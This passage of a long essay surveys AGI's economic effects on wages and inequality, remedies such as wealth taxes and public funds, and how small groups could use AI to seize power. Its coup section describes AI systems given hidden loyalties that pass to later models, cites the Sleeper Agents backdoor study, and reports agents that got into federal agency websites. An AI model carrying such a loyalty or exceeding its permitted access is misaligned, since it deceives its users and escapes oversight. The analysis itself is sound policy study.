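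Restrepo also argues that wages as a whole would be higher than before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things exactly as they used to, they would earn their old wages there. If the AI economy paid them less than that, moving them would raise total output, but in a competitive market, any change that raised output would already have happened. So the AI economy must pay workers, on average, at least as much as they earned before.

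The weak point is that the zone would need land for its farmers and electricity for its factories, and would have to outbid data centres for both. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if resources other than computing power and labour are scarce. He thinks the damage would be limited, because AGI would also help to expand the supply of energy and usable land, and because total income from everything except computers would still rise. But people who own no land would gain nothing from higher rents. Kulveit and colleagues call this danger absolute disempowerment.

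The result also concerns total wages, so individual workers can lose heavily. If a shortage of computing power limits automation, machines take over gradually and workers have time to change jobs. If the limit is missing algorithms, the last people whose skills machines can't copy may earn very high wages, then lose them suddenly when someone finds the right algorithm. A court interpreter might see her pay double as other translators' work disappears, train two apprentices, and then find that all three are competing with a cheap program.

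Some people answer this concern by pointing to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that, in the simplest models, people remain as physically capable as before and trade with machines should make their labour worth more, but it adds that wages could still fall to zero. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the principle doesn't guarantee enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or a wage that anyone could live on.

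A stronger reason to expect high wages is that people may want some things done by a human being. Restrepo doubts this would matter much. He imagines an AI therapist with the combined skill of the world's best, available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would insist on a person. He may be right about therapy, but with football, weddings and funerals, people seem to be paying largely for the human being, which no amount of computing power would supply. If rich owners spent a fifth of their income on things like these, workers would still receive about a fifth of national income, and their wages would rise with the owners' wealth. Nobody knows what fraction owners would spend this way, though it could be the most important number in the dispute.

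### How unequal ownership could become

Trammell and Patel's essay is about what happens once most income goes to capital. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow across generations, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because while machines needed workers, accumulating capital lowered its return and raised wages, which limited inequality. They think he will be right once machines no longer need workers, because that limit will disappear.

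The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% own no shares in listed companies. If income came only from capital, income inequality would move towards the figures for wealth and shares. The highest Gini coefficient for income on record in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

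Who receives the income would also depend on the kind of wealth people own. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, usually their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or chips. Many of the fastest-growing companies are private, so only founders, early employees and large investors can get shares in them. By Trammell and Patel's figures, private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

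Differences in saving would then widen the gap further. Take two families that each own a million euros of capital and earn 10% a year on it. One saves half its income, so its wealth grows by 5% a year, and the other saves four fifths, so its wealth grows by 8%. After fifty years the thriftier family is four times as rich, and after a century nearly seventeen times. Today a talented child of the poorer family could close some of the gap by earning a high salary. Full automation would eliminate such salaries, so a family that spent its fortune could probably never earn it back.

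Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that Trammell and Patel jump from "machines will replace workers more easily" to "labour's share will fall to zero". Capital's share could rise from 40% to 70% or 80% and stay there. He argues that it can approach 100% only if labour becomes worthless or capital keeps accumulating forever, and investors will keep adding capital only while it pays them enough. AI hardware loses value fast because next year's chips are better. If a chip loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return on top, it has to earn 33% a year to be worth buying, however many chips there already are. Albrecht notes that Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, also thinks Trammell and Patel's outcome holds only under very particular conditions.

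Albrecht is right that a rising share need not reach 100%, which matters because labour with 25% of a much larger income could be better off than it is now. His point about obsolescence is less convincing. The new chip that makes the old one worthless also does more work per euro, so the total amount of machine work can keep growing even though each chip loses value quickly. He also describes labour as worthless if machines are perfect substitutes for it, but in the table above the wage stays where it was and only labour's share falls as machines multiply. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given and does not model decisions about saving, so whether investors would keep paying for that growth is one of the main questions his result leaves open.

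### Evidence from the labour market

Employment data could show whether firms have begun to replace people. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses ADP's monthly payroll records for millions of American workers. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The study found little change in pay. The fall in employment was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was absent where they mostly use it as an aid.

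Interest rates also rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic began to cut back. To account for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm, and they found the same pattern when they left out technology companies. These checks rule out the simplest version of the objection, but firms under pressure may still stop hiring junior programmers sooner than junior receptionists for reasons unrelated to AI.

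Other studies found almost no effect on the labour market. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time but had no detectable effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. In October 2025, Yale's Budget Lab reported no clear disruption across the American labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

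These findings can all be true at once. People in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce, so a 13% drop for some of them would barely show up in national figures. Danish firms might also have left their existing staff alone while hiring fewer beginners.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) reviews smaller studies that suggest how the gains and losses arise. In an experiment with 453 professionals, ChatGPT cut the time needed for writing tasks by 40% and raised quality by 18%. Among 5,172 customer-support agents, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%, with the largest gains for beginners. Freelancers in occupations that text and image generators could replace lost work and income, even if they had a good track record. Meanwhile, American firms that invested more in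 AI grew faster and took on more staff. A company whose support agents become 15% faster can serve more customers, shorten the working week or dismiss some agents, and we can't predict which it will choose from the productivity figure alone.

The payroll and Danish data predate 2026, when systems such as GPT-6 Astra began to handle whole professional tasks with little guidance. They show what happened when AI did parts of some jobs. Past automation usually raised wages in that situation, so a small effect so far is weak evidence of what AGI would do. A lasting fall in labour's share of national income, alongside heavy spending on AI, would be better evidence for the models of full automation than layoffs in any one occupation.

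### Would owning shares protect anyone?

Some people who work in AI talk about a coming "permanent underclass" of people who own no capital by the time machines do all the work, and who will never be able to acquire any after that. The natural response to this prospect is to buy shares before then.

Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, argued in June 2026 that this wouldn't work. He imagines an economy in which machines do everything, with a state above it that enforces property rights and a thin layer of shareholders in between. The shareholders do no work, command no troops and run no ministries, and their legal claims are worth something only while the state honours them. In a war or some other emergency, the state might take their factories. Today a government that seizes companies usually loses by it, because managers leave, engineers stop trying and investors stay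 away. Aligned AI would work just as hard for the new owner, so the government would lose much less. Borretti makes a separate claim that the officials would eventually lose control to the machines as well.

Shareholders have lost their companies to governments before. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when police arrested him in 2003. Within a few years, most of his oil company, Yukos, belonged to a state-owned rival, and oil production continued. Despite his wealth, he couldn't stop a government that controlled the courts and the police.

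Borretti's conclusion is much weaker in a country with working courts and elections. He treats the state as an actor with its own purposes, but a democratic government has to answer to voters, and about 58% of Americans own some shares. A government that seized everyone's pension would lose the next election. Expropriating a few hundred billionaires would be easier, but if the government shared out the proceeds, most people would regard that as redistribution, and it would make a permanent underclass less likely. The frightening case is a government that no longer answers to voters, because shares would then be as insecure as everything else people have.

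Others share Borretti's doubts about property. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, criticises Trammell and Patel for leaving key assumptions unstated, and doubts that human property rights would survive in the world they describe. *Let them eat Nvidia chips* quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd to imagine AI with fantastic abilities but assume that the property laws of 2025 would still apply. The essay concludes from this that people would demand redistribution along the way and get it, unless the change happened overnight.

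Guive Assadi proposes a different safeguard in a podcast interview, AXRP's *48* (2026). He would let AI systems own property. They would then depend on the same legal system that protects people's savings, so robbing people would endanger their own holdings. The proposal addresses theft by AI systems with interests of their own, but not theft by a government whose machines obey it, which is what Borretti describes. It would also give AI systems a growing share of the capital that people are worried about losing.

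### Taxes, public funds and universal shares

Trammell and Patel conclude that a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They argue that redistribution should be easier in one respect, because there would be no need to let people keep high earnings to reward hard work. Daron Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that American democracy would not survive a path of lost jobs and rising inequality. Discussing a Californian proposal for a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, he said that wealth taxes may be necessary, though not sufficient. An owner earning 10% a year would make back the 5% in about six months, so a single tax of this size would do little against the growth that Trammell and Patel expect.

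Capital can also move to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so that all new investment goes to the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after around a decade if returns were 5% a year, and within a year if they were 100%. Automated factories would also be less tied to places with skilled workers. A country that refused to join a tax agreement could soon grow too rich and powerful for the others to punish.

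Albrecht objects that the tax would hurt workers even if every country joined. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax. If the tax takes half the return, machines must earn 8% before tax, so people build fewer of them. Where production still needs both workers and machines, fewer machines mean lower wages. This is a serious argument against taxing capital heavily in the near future, but a much weaker one under full automation, when a worker's pay depends on the cost of the machine that could replace them and no longer on how many machines there are to work with. The tax would still slow growth, as Trammell and Patel accept, but most people would be living on the revenue.

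The choice of tax could therefore change over time. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid back to everyone in equal amounts, would discourage saving less than a tax on capital, and Trammell and Patel agree that it would be efficient in an automated economy. It would raise the incomes of the poor but wouldn't stop ownership from concentrating. A tax on land and mineral deposits wouldn't drive anything abroad, because neither can be moved. But natural resources currently earn only about 5% of world income, so even taxing away all of that 5% would leave most capital income untouched.

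A public fund would give people a share of the capital itself. Norway's government spends 3% of its oil fund each year on public services, or about 9,000 dollars per citizen. Alaska invests part of its oil income in a similar fund and has paid residents a dividend since 1982, usually between 1,000 and 2,000 dollars a year.

The substitution model gives a rough idea of how large an AI fund would have to be. With perfect substitutes and ten times as much capital, a fund that owned 15% of all capital would earn enough to pay every worker the full old average wage. It couldn't pay out all its earnings, because it would have to replace worn-out machines and reinvest enough to stop its share from shrinking as other owners invested, so it might need to own 30% or more. That is a large share, but far short of nationalising the economy. Governments could start building the fund now, for instance by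 accepting part of companies' taxes in new shares. A fund of that size could also invest in private companies that small savers can't reach. Its drawback is political, because whoever ran it would have a say in a third of the economy.

Universal shares avoid this by giving the capital to individuals. Russia tried something similar in 1992, when it gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and managers and financiers ended up with much of Russian industry. Trammell and Patel suggest that a future government might have to limit how fast people could spend their assets, since anyone who spent everything could never earn it back. A share that nobody can sell is close to a basic income, except that the payment rises and falls with profits. People might also find it harder to accept losing a share they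 own than a benefit they receive.

Restrepo mentions both a universal income and treating computing power as a public resource, like land. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, also favour a wealth tax and a basic income, as part of a wider case against pursuing economic growth. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* argues instead that AI itself probably won't produce an underclass, but that a basic income paid for by AI might, by supporting people who had dropped out of work. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the Alaskan dividend didn't reduce overall employment, which gives little support to that fear. But the dividend is only a couple of thousand dollars a year, so we can't tell from it how people would respond to an income they could live on.

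All of these remedies work best in countries that have AI companies to tax. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that Americans have some protection against becoming an underclass, while people in countries that build no frontier AI may be far more exposed, even if the AI is perfectly safe. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, largely because companies could bring modern equipment to people who would work for low wages. Bangladesh has clothing factories for this reason. If robots could sew shirts as cheaply in Ohio, a Bangladeshi seamstress would lose her job to machines that only the US could tax, and she would have no vote there.

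## Could a few people use AGI to seize or keep political control?

Public funds and taxes on capital protect people only while the government that runs them answers to voters. A small group could deliberately end that accountability by staging a coup or refusing to leave office. People have done both throughout history, but they have always needed many others to help them, and AGI might be able to do the work of those helpers.

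### Why seizing power takes so many people

In March 1920 about 5,000 soldiers marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official from East Prussia, as chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled, but Kapp couldn't govern and gave up after four days. Senior civil servants refused to carry out his orders, the central bank refused to give him cash to pay his troops, and a general strike stopped the trains and cut off water and electricity.

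However, refusal had also helped the coup's leader. The government fled because the army's commanders would not order their men to fire on fellow soldiers. Machines that obeyed the defence minister might have stopped the coup on the first morning. Obedient machines can therefore strengthen a lawful government as well as people trying to overthrow it.

Plotters also need helpers who keep quiet. If each person who learns of a plot has a 2% chance of reporting it, a plot among five people stays secret about 90% of the time, one among 100 about 13% of the time, and one among 500 almost never. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but in reality they watch one another first. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers mostly want to end up on the winning side, so a few battalions can succeed by seizing the radio station and convincing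 everyone else that they have already won.

*Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* points out that plotters still need helpers after a coup, because officials can carry out orders very slowly. A plotter with loyal machines could stop needing human helpers at once, without waiting for people to gradually lose their leverage.

### AI-enabled coups

The fullest account of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They argue that a handful of people, or even one person, could take over an established democracy using AI systems that surpass the best human experts at the skills a coup requires, such as designing weapons, planning and breaking into computers. They worry about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects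 doing this.

Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Davidson and colleagues are most concerned about the army. A country that fears its rivals' drones might field autonomous weapons quickly, and a forceful president might insist that the weapons follow presidential orders even when those orders are illegal. Loyal AI in the civil service could help a government watch, censor and prosecute its opponents until elections no longer threatened it. A general strike like the one in 1920 would achieve little if machines could run the trains and power stations.

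An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, so that it seemed to serve its users and the law while really working for one person. Developers could build a whole AI workforce from one compromised system. Davidson and colleagues think company leaders pose the greatest risk here, particularly once AI systems do most of a company's research, because a chief executive could then order those systems to add a hidden loyalty without any employee knowing. Each generation of systems could pass the loyalty on to the next, and eventually to systems that an army buys.

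Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, demonstrated part of this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to behave well until a particular cue appeared, and standard safety training didn't remove the hidden behaviour. But that behaviour was a simple habit, and it would be much harder to create a loyalty that survived several generations of retraining and guided a long, complicated plot.

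Finally, a few people might have AI that nobody else can use. Only a few organisations can afford to build the most advanced systems, and an intelligence explosion could put one of them far ahead. Executives or officials within that organisation could then keep the best system to themselves, citing security. This would give them the equivalent of millions of expert advisers who would not leak information to the press.

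How someone used these advantages would depend on their position. A president could ignore the courts, arrest opponents and cancel an election, which political scientists call a self-coup. The president might not need to do any of this if a superhuman AI strategist found enough gaps in the constitution. The head of a company has no army and would have to build weapons in secret, break into the army's automated systems, or wait until the army had bought systems secretly designed to obey the company's head. Controlling part of the armed forces might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest stayed in barracks.

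Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to require their models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a hidden loyalty. Independent teams should search the models for such loyalties, and several independent bodies should have access to the best systems. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no one person can command enough of it to stage a coup. They should also not merge the leading AI projects into a single national one unless other dangers make that necessary. Powerful people have some reason to agree to these measures now, since none of them knows who would otherwise be able to stage a coup.

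The account is most convincing for a country whose army already relies on machines. As long as soldiers are human, even a superhuman AI planner has to win their support or stop them from intervening, and its ability to do that is much less clear than its ability to fly a drone. How quickly armies automate may therefore matter as much as the pace of AI research.

### Does solving alignment make this worse?

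A would-be dictator needs AI that follows orders, so research on making AI obey might also help people misuse it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine this implication. They think a misaligned AGI, one with goals its makers didn't intend, could well disempower humanity. But if an AGI is powerful enough to do that and does whatever a certain group wants, that group can disempower everyone else. The philosopher Simon Friederich had already argued that this follows from the meaning of alignment.

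Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the meaning of "alignment" alone implies that an aligned AGI could help a few people take control. That depends on whose goals the system shares. A system aligned with one company's board may ignore everyone else's interests, but one aligned with everyone whose interests count morally would take all those interests into account.

It also depends on whether the system adapts when those goals change. Seizing power takes many steps, and plotters revise their plans, so a system that follows each new instruction would help them much more than one that holds to the goals it had when training ended. Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI system could be safe enough not to take over by itself without being obedient enough to carry out a long plot. Another might obey well enough to do one catastrophic thing for a dictator and still be liable to turn on everyone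 later.

The methods developers use to train AI models work for almost any goal. A common one is to have people compare a model's answers and then train the model to give the kind they prefer. If those people prefer answers that obey a general, the model learns to obey the general. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes a method in which an AI model does much of the comparing according to written principles, and acknowledges that this could make harmful systems easier to train. A small amount of further training can also undo a model's earlier safety training, so even an AGI that began by serving everyone might end up serving whoever could retrain it. A model's designers have more control over it than users who sometimes trick it into misbehaving, because designers can change what it tries to do.

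One answer is to build AGI that resists misuse. Such a system would probably succeed if it were more capable than the people trying to misuse it. But customers don't want an assistant that refuses their requests, and many safety researchers want AI to be "corrigible", meaning that people can correct or redirect it. A system that accepts correction from its rightful operators may also accept it from people who have ousted them.

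Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see more promise in robustness, which means keeping a system's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or deceptive inputs, because this doesn't give anyone a new means of control. They put even more weight on governance. Slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments and making companies liable for harm could all reduce the danger from misaligned AI without making misuse easier. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is harder to judge because it keeps a few people from monopolising the model but lets anyone retrain it.

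### Company leaders, heads of government and autocracies

Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that we should worry about the leaders of AI companies. She expects countries to need AI to defend themselves against AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. The top companies are now within a few months of one another. If AI sped up research enormously, a lead of a few months could become a vast difference in ability, and people could then defend themselves against the leading company's AI only by using that same AI. If those systems were loyal to the chief executive, Cotra writes, it would be as though foreign double agents ran the whole government. The company might instead keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that could threaten the American military.

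Forethought's *AGI and World Government* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a private company is the least likely kind of AGI project to end up governing the world, because the company's own government starts with far more military and police power and can monitor the company. Companies also start far behind economically. No company earns as much as 1% of world income, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. The police could also act against a company's data centres, which need permits, staff and a power supply.

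This reasoning is persuasive if the government notices in time and can still act without the company's help. In Cotra's scenario, it can't. In the comments on her essay, a reader called Linch suggests that governments are more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, and that the executive branch would then decide what the most advanced AI systems are loyal to. That would take power away from company leaders but give it to a president.

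A head of government starts much closer to seizing control, because he or she already commands the army, can openly demand loyal AI systems and can call opponents a threat to national security. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some soldiers dawdled and avoided using force, and 190 members reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon gave way within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it credited both the resistance of citizens and the half-hearted way soldiers and police had carried out their orders. Drones sent in place of those soldiers would not have held back unless someone had designed them to do so.

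An autocrat already rules without competitive elections, but AI could protect him from his own officers, who are often best placed to remove him. If his country's AI were far enough ahead, it might then let him overpower other countries. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put this danger first in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He described four tools for seizing or keeping power: swarms of autonomous weapons, surveillance of a whole population, personalised propaganda, and AI advice on strategy. He considered the Chinese Communist Party the greatest concern, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other autocracies that host large data centres, and AI companies.

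Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China and give democracies AI for their defence. But he would rule out using it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own citizens, and he thinks democracies may need autonomous weapons but should build them with great caution. He includes his own industry in his ranking of threats, which he admits is awkward for him, but he puts it last. His policy is also risky because the weapons that protect a democracy from a foreign autocrat are the same ones a president would need for a coup.

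Companies and governments may also work together to take or keep control. *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (Fortunato, 2026) describes the American state as bound to a few companies that are accountable to shareholders, and says China has abolished the division between public and private power. On that view, a company and its government are more likely to want the same thing than to fight each other for power.

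### Putting numbers on it

The pseudonymous nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post of 26 November that Forethought's newsletter also carried, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. Heads of government account for more than half of it. In the likeliest route, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, and in the next an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can watch its power grow and is able to step in. (The limit of 25 is less exotic than it sounds. China's Politburo had 24 members when the party chose it in 2022.)

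Both figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment. To get an unconditional figure, one has to multiply by the chances of those two things:

chance of control by fewer than 25 people ≥ P(superintelligence) × P(alignment solved, if superintelligence arrives) × 23%

The first two columns below are examples rather than forecasts.

| Superintelligence this century | Alignment solved, if it arrives | Fewer than 25 people in control | Routes led by a company head |
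|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 17% | 6% |
| 80% | 50% | 9% | 3% |
| 50% | 30% | 3% | 1% |

The results are minimums, because a small group might also take control with weaker AI, or with systems that obey the group only most of the time.

All of these numbers depend on one author's judgements. nonplus describes them as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. There are no similar cases on record to check them against. The order of the routes is more useful than the 23%, because it is based on who already commands force and who would have to get past them, which other people can examine.

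The figures also help in judging whether alignment research does more harm than good. Suppose superintelligence has an 80% chance of being built, and better research raises the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 80%. The chance of rule by fewer than 25 people then rises from 9% to 15%, but the chance of a misaligned superintelligence falls from 40% to 16%. If half of the misaligned cases would end in disaster, the chance of such a disaster falls from 20% to 8%, twice as much as the chance of rule by a few rises. On nonplus's estimate, and if the two outcomes are equally bad, solving alignment reduces the total danger as long as a misaligned superintelligence has more than a 23% chance of causing a disaster. That threshold would be higher for someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be worse than extinction.

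### Two tests in 2026

A dispute in early 2026 showed how a government can respond when an AI company refuses its demands. The Pentagon, which already had Anthropic's models running on its classified networks, wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline for the company to agree, and the company let it pass. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks and said the agreement contained similar limits.

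Anthropic sued. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order against the company.

The Pentagon argued, reasonably, that elected leaders and the law should decide how the army uses its tools, not a supplier. Anyone worried about the power of company leaders has reason for some sympathy with that argument. But the dispute also showed that a company's terms of use are weak protection against a president. Anthropic could withhold its own models, but the government could punish it for doing so, and the Pentagon could find another supplier. Only a court could restrain the government, and the early rulings were mixed.

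The government had an opportunity to restrain the companies on September 29, when about 20 technology executives and investors had lunch at the White House. Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment there. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) gives a critical account of it. The commitment encourages companies to adopt internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions by their AI systems, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, which according to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta means each company's board of directors. No public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, promised "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement, but didn't say what they would be.

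An audit that goes to the board may catch a careless engineer, but it offers little protection against a chief executive who controls the board, such as Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta. Because the commitment is about unintended intrusions, it also leaves out hidden loyalties, which someone would plant on purpose.

The events before the lunch cast doubt on the view that a government can see what its companies are doing. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year. According to Görgen, the company hadn't noticed, and researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered it. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI was plotting anything. But if it takes outside researchers to discover that a company's AI has accidentally got into two federal agencies'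 websites, Washington might also miss something that a company was trying to hide.

In February the government quickly punished a company that had defied it, and in September it let cooperating companies police themselves. This fits nonplus's ranking fairly well. A chief executive who moved against the president would probably be in serious trouble, but it is much less clear who would stop them if they acted together.

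### Rivals, divided forces and machines that refuse

Competition between AI companies is a good reason to doubt that one of them could seize power, as long as the race stays close, and it is many people's first objection. If four companies have AI of similar quality, any of them can help the government defend itself against the others. Cotra would like the race to stay close, but she notes that nobody can easily arrange this and that a tighter race leaves companies less time to make their systems safe. Competition also doesn't restrain a president, who can buy AI from whichever company asks the least about how it will be used.

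Governments are divided as well. The United States has a separate National Guard in each state and around 18,000 police agencies, many of which answer to mayors, sheriffs or governors whom the president can't dismiss. A plot would have to defeat these bodies or keep them out of the way, which is a serious obstacle. The obstacle would be smaller if they all ran on the same AI model, because a single hidden loyalty in that model could affect all of them. Davidson and colleagues therefore want governments to use several suppliers. The suppliers would also have to be independent of each other, which they wouldn't be if they all resold one developer's model.

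Shared access to the best AI would help those bodies keep up. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar favoured ensuring that several branches of government have the best systems. A parliamentary committee could use them to check what a ministry's software does, and a court could use them to examine evidence that clerks would not have time to read. Cotra would go further and require companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it.

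Her rule would make a secret lead much harder to keep, but it would also put dangerous abilities on sale as soon as a company began to use them. Giving early access to courts, legislatures and auditors instead would avoid much of that problem. Either way, those with access would still need computers to run the model, and a company running ten million copies would have an enormous advantage over a committee that can afford a thousand.

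The remaining safeguard is AI that refuses to take part. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even from the people they work for. Otherwise the agents would be "AI henchmen" that do what a human employee might refuse to do for fear of prison. Cotra also wants companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. If it worked, this would restore some of the protection that civil servants provided in 1920 by refusing to work for Kapp, and it would apply to both presidents and chief executives.

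South Korea's night of martial law shows how hard it might be for a machine to apply the law. Yoon was the lawful president, and the constitution lets a president declare martial law in an emergency, so a law-following drone might reasonably have flown to the National Assembly on his orders. But the constitution gives him no power to suspend the Assembly, and it obliges him to lift martial law if a majority of members demand it, so the drone should have refused to keep them out. It would have had to work this out in minutes, while the president's lawyers told it the opposite. Developers could make such cases easier by deciding in advance whose ruling the machine should accept when officials disagree, such as a named court's.

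A ruler can also change the law first. In March 1933 the German parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without it. Police had already arrested many of the Communist members, and stormtroopers stood in the building during the vote. A machine that checked only the vote count would have accepted the result. Checking whether members had been free to vote would have required the kind of political judgement that many people would rather not leave to machines.

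Even a well-designed rule is useful only if the company has trained its models to follow it. Cotra therefore wants internal company controls that would make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do something different, and a third party to verify that the controls work. Under the White House commitment, an auditor could do some of this checking but would report to the company's own board.

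## How could decisions pass to machines without anyone seizing them?

Even if nobody wanted power, a country's officials could legally hand over their decisions to a machine, one at a time, because it was good at making them. A machine that refused illegal orders might stop a coup, but it wouldn't prevent this. In the example of the disability benefits office, the official ended up signing rulings that the software had in effect made, because its advice was usually right and the growing caseload left too little time to check it. The change becomes harder to reverse over time, because people who no longer work out the answers themselves get worse at it, and new staff never learn how.

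### From thirty minutes to twenty-four seconds

An official with four minutes to rule on a disability claim can still notice that something looks odd, but could easily lose even that chance. Suppose the benefits office began with 20 officials, who each spent six hours a day on files and half an hour on each file. Software then let 8 officials handle three times as many claims, which left four minutes for each. Later, claimants started using AI assistants to write applications and appeals, the office began to recheck every claimant each month, and the number of rulings rose tenfold.

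| Stage | Rulings a day | Officials | Time for each ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 240 | 20 | 30 minutes |
| Software recommends a ruling | 720 | 8 | 4 minutes |
| AI-written claims and monthly rechecks | 7,200 | 8 | 24 seconds |

In 24 seconds an official can read the recommendation and perhaps a paragraph of the medical evidence. If explaining a rejection takes 20 minutes, each one uses up the time for 50 other rulings.

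Suppose the software is wrong in 2% of cases, or 144 a day. Officials who spent half an hour on each file might catch three quarters of these errors, or 108. At 24 seconds a file, they might catch one in twenty, or about 7. Spending half an hour on every file would take 600 officials instead of 8. If each official costs 250 euros a day, the extra 592 would cost 148,000 euros a day and catch about 100 more errors, or nearly 1,500 euros per extra error caught. A manager could reasonably decide to spend the money on higher benefits instead.

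If a better version of the software is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, the same 592 officials would catch about 25 more errors a day, at a cost of almost 6,000 euros each. So as the software improves, human checking becomes harder to justify, although each remaining error matters just as much to the claimant.

### Why nobody stops to check

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition pushes companies to drop human approval. A benefits office has no competitors, but it faces pressure too. Its managers still have to explain why a neighbouring region spends half as much per claim. And once thousands of people send in forty-page appeals written by AI, the office needs AI to read them.

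Some decisions also happen too fast for a person to intervene. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost about 440 million dollars in 45 minutes while its staff tried to work out what was wrong. They had the authority to stop the software, but didn't know which part to switch off.

Complexity causes a similar problem even when there is plenty of time. A railway manager can check whether one train has a driver, but can't tell by reading a new national timetable whether a better one exists. If the AI system that wrote the timetable predicts that moving one train would delay forty others, the manager has to trust that prediction or ask another AI system.

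Liability makes people reluctant to overrule a machine. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had spotted the bleed, but only 50% did if the AI had missed it too. A doctor who knows this has a reason to go along with the AI even when she doubts it. Her employer also has a reason to keep her signature on the report. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. This helps explain why doctors would still be signing reports long after they had stopped checking the AI's work.

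### Doctors given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. It was first described in aviation. Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can give doctors cases with known answers and plant mistakes in the machine's advice.

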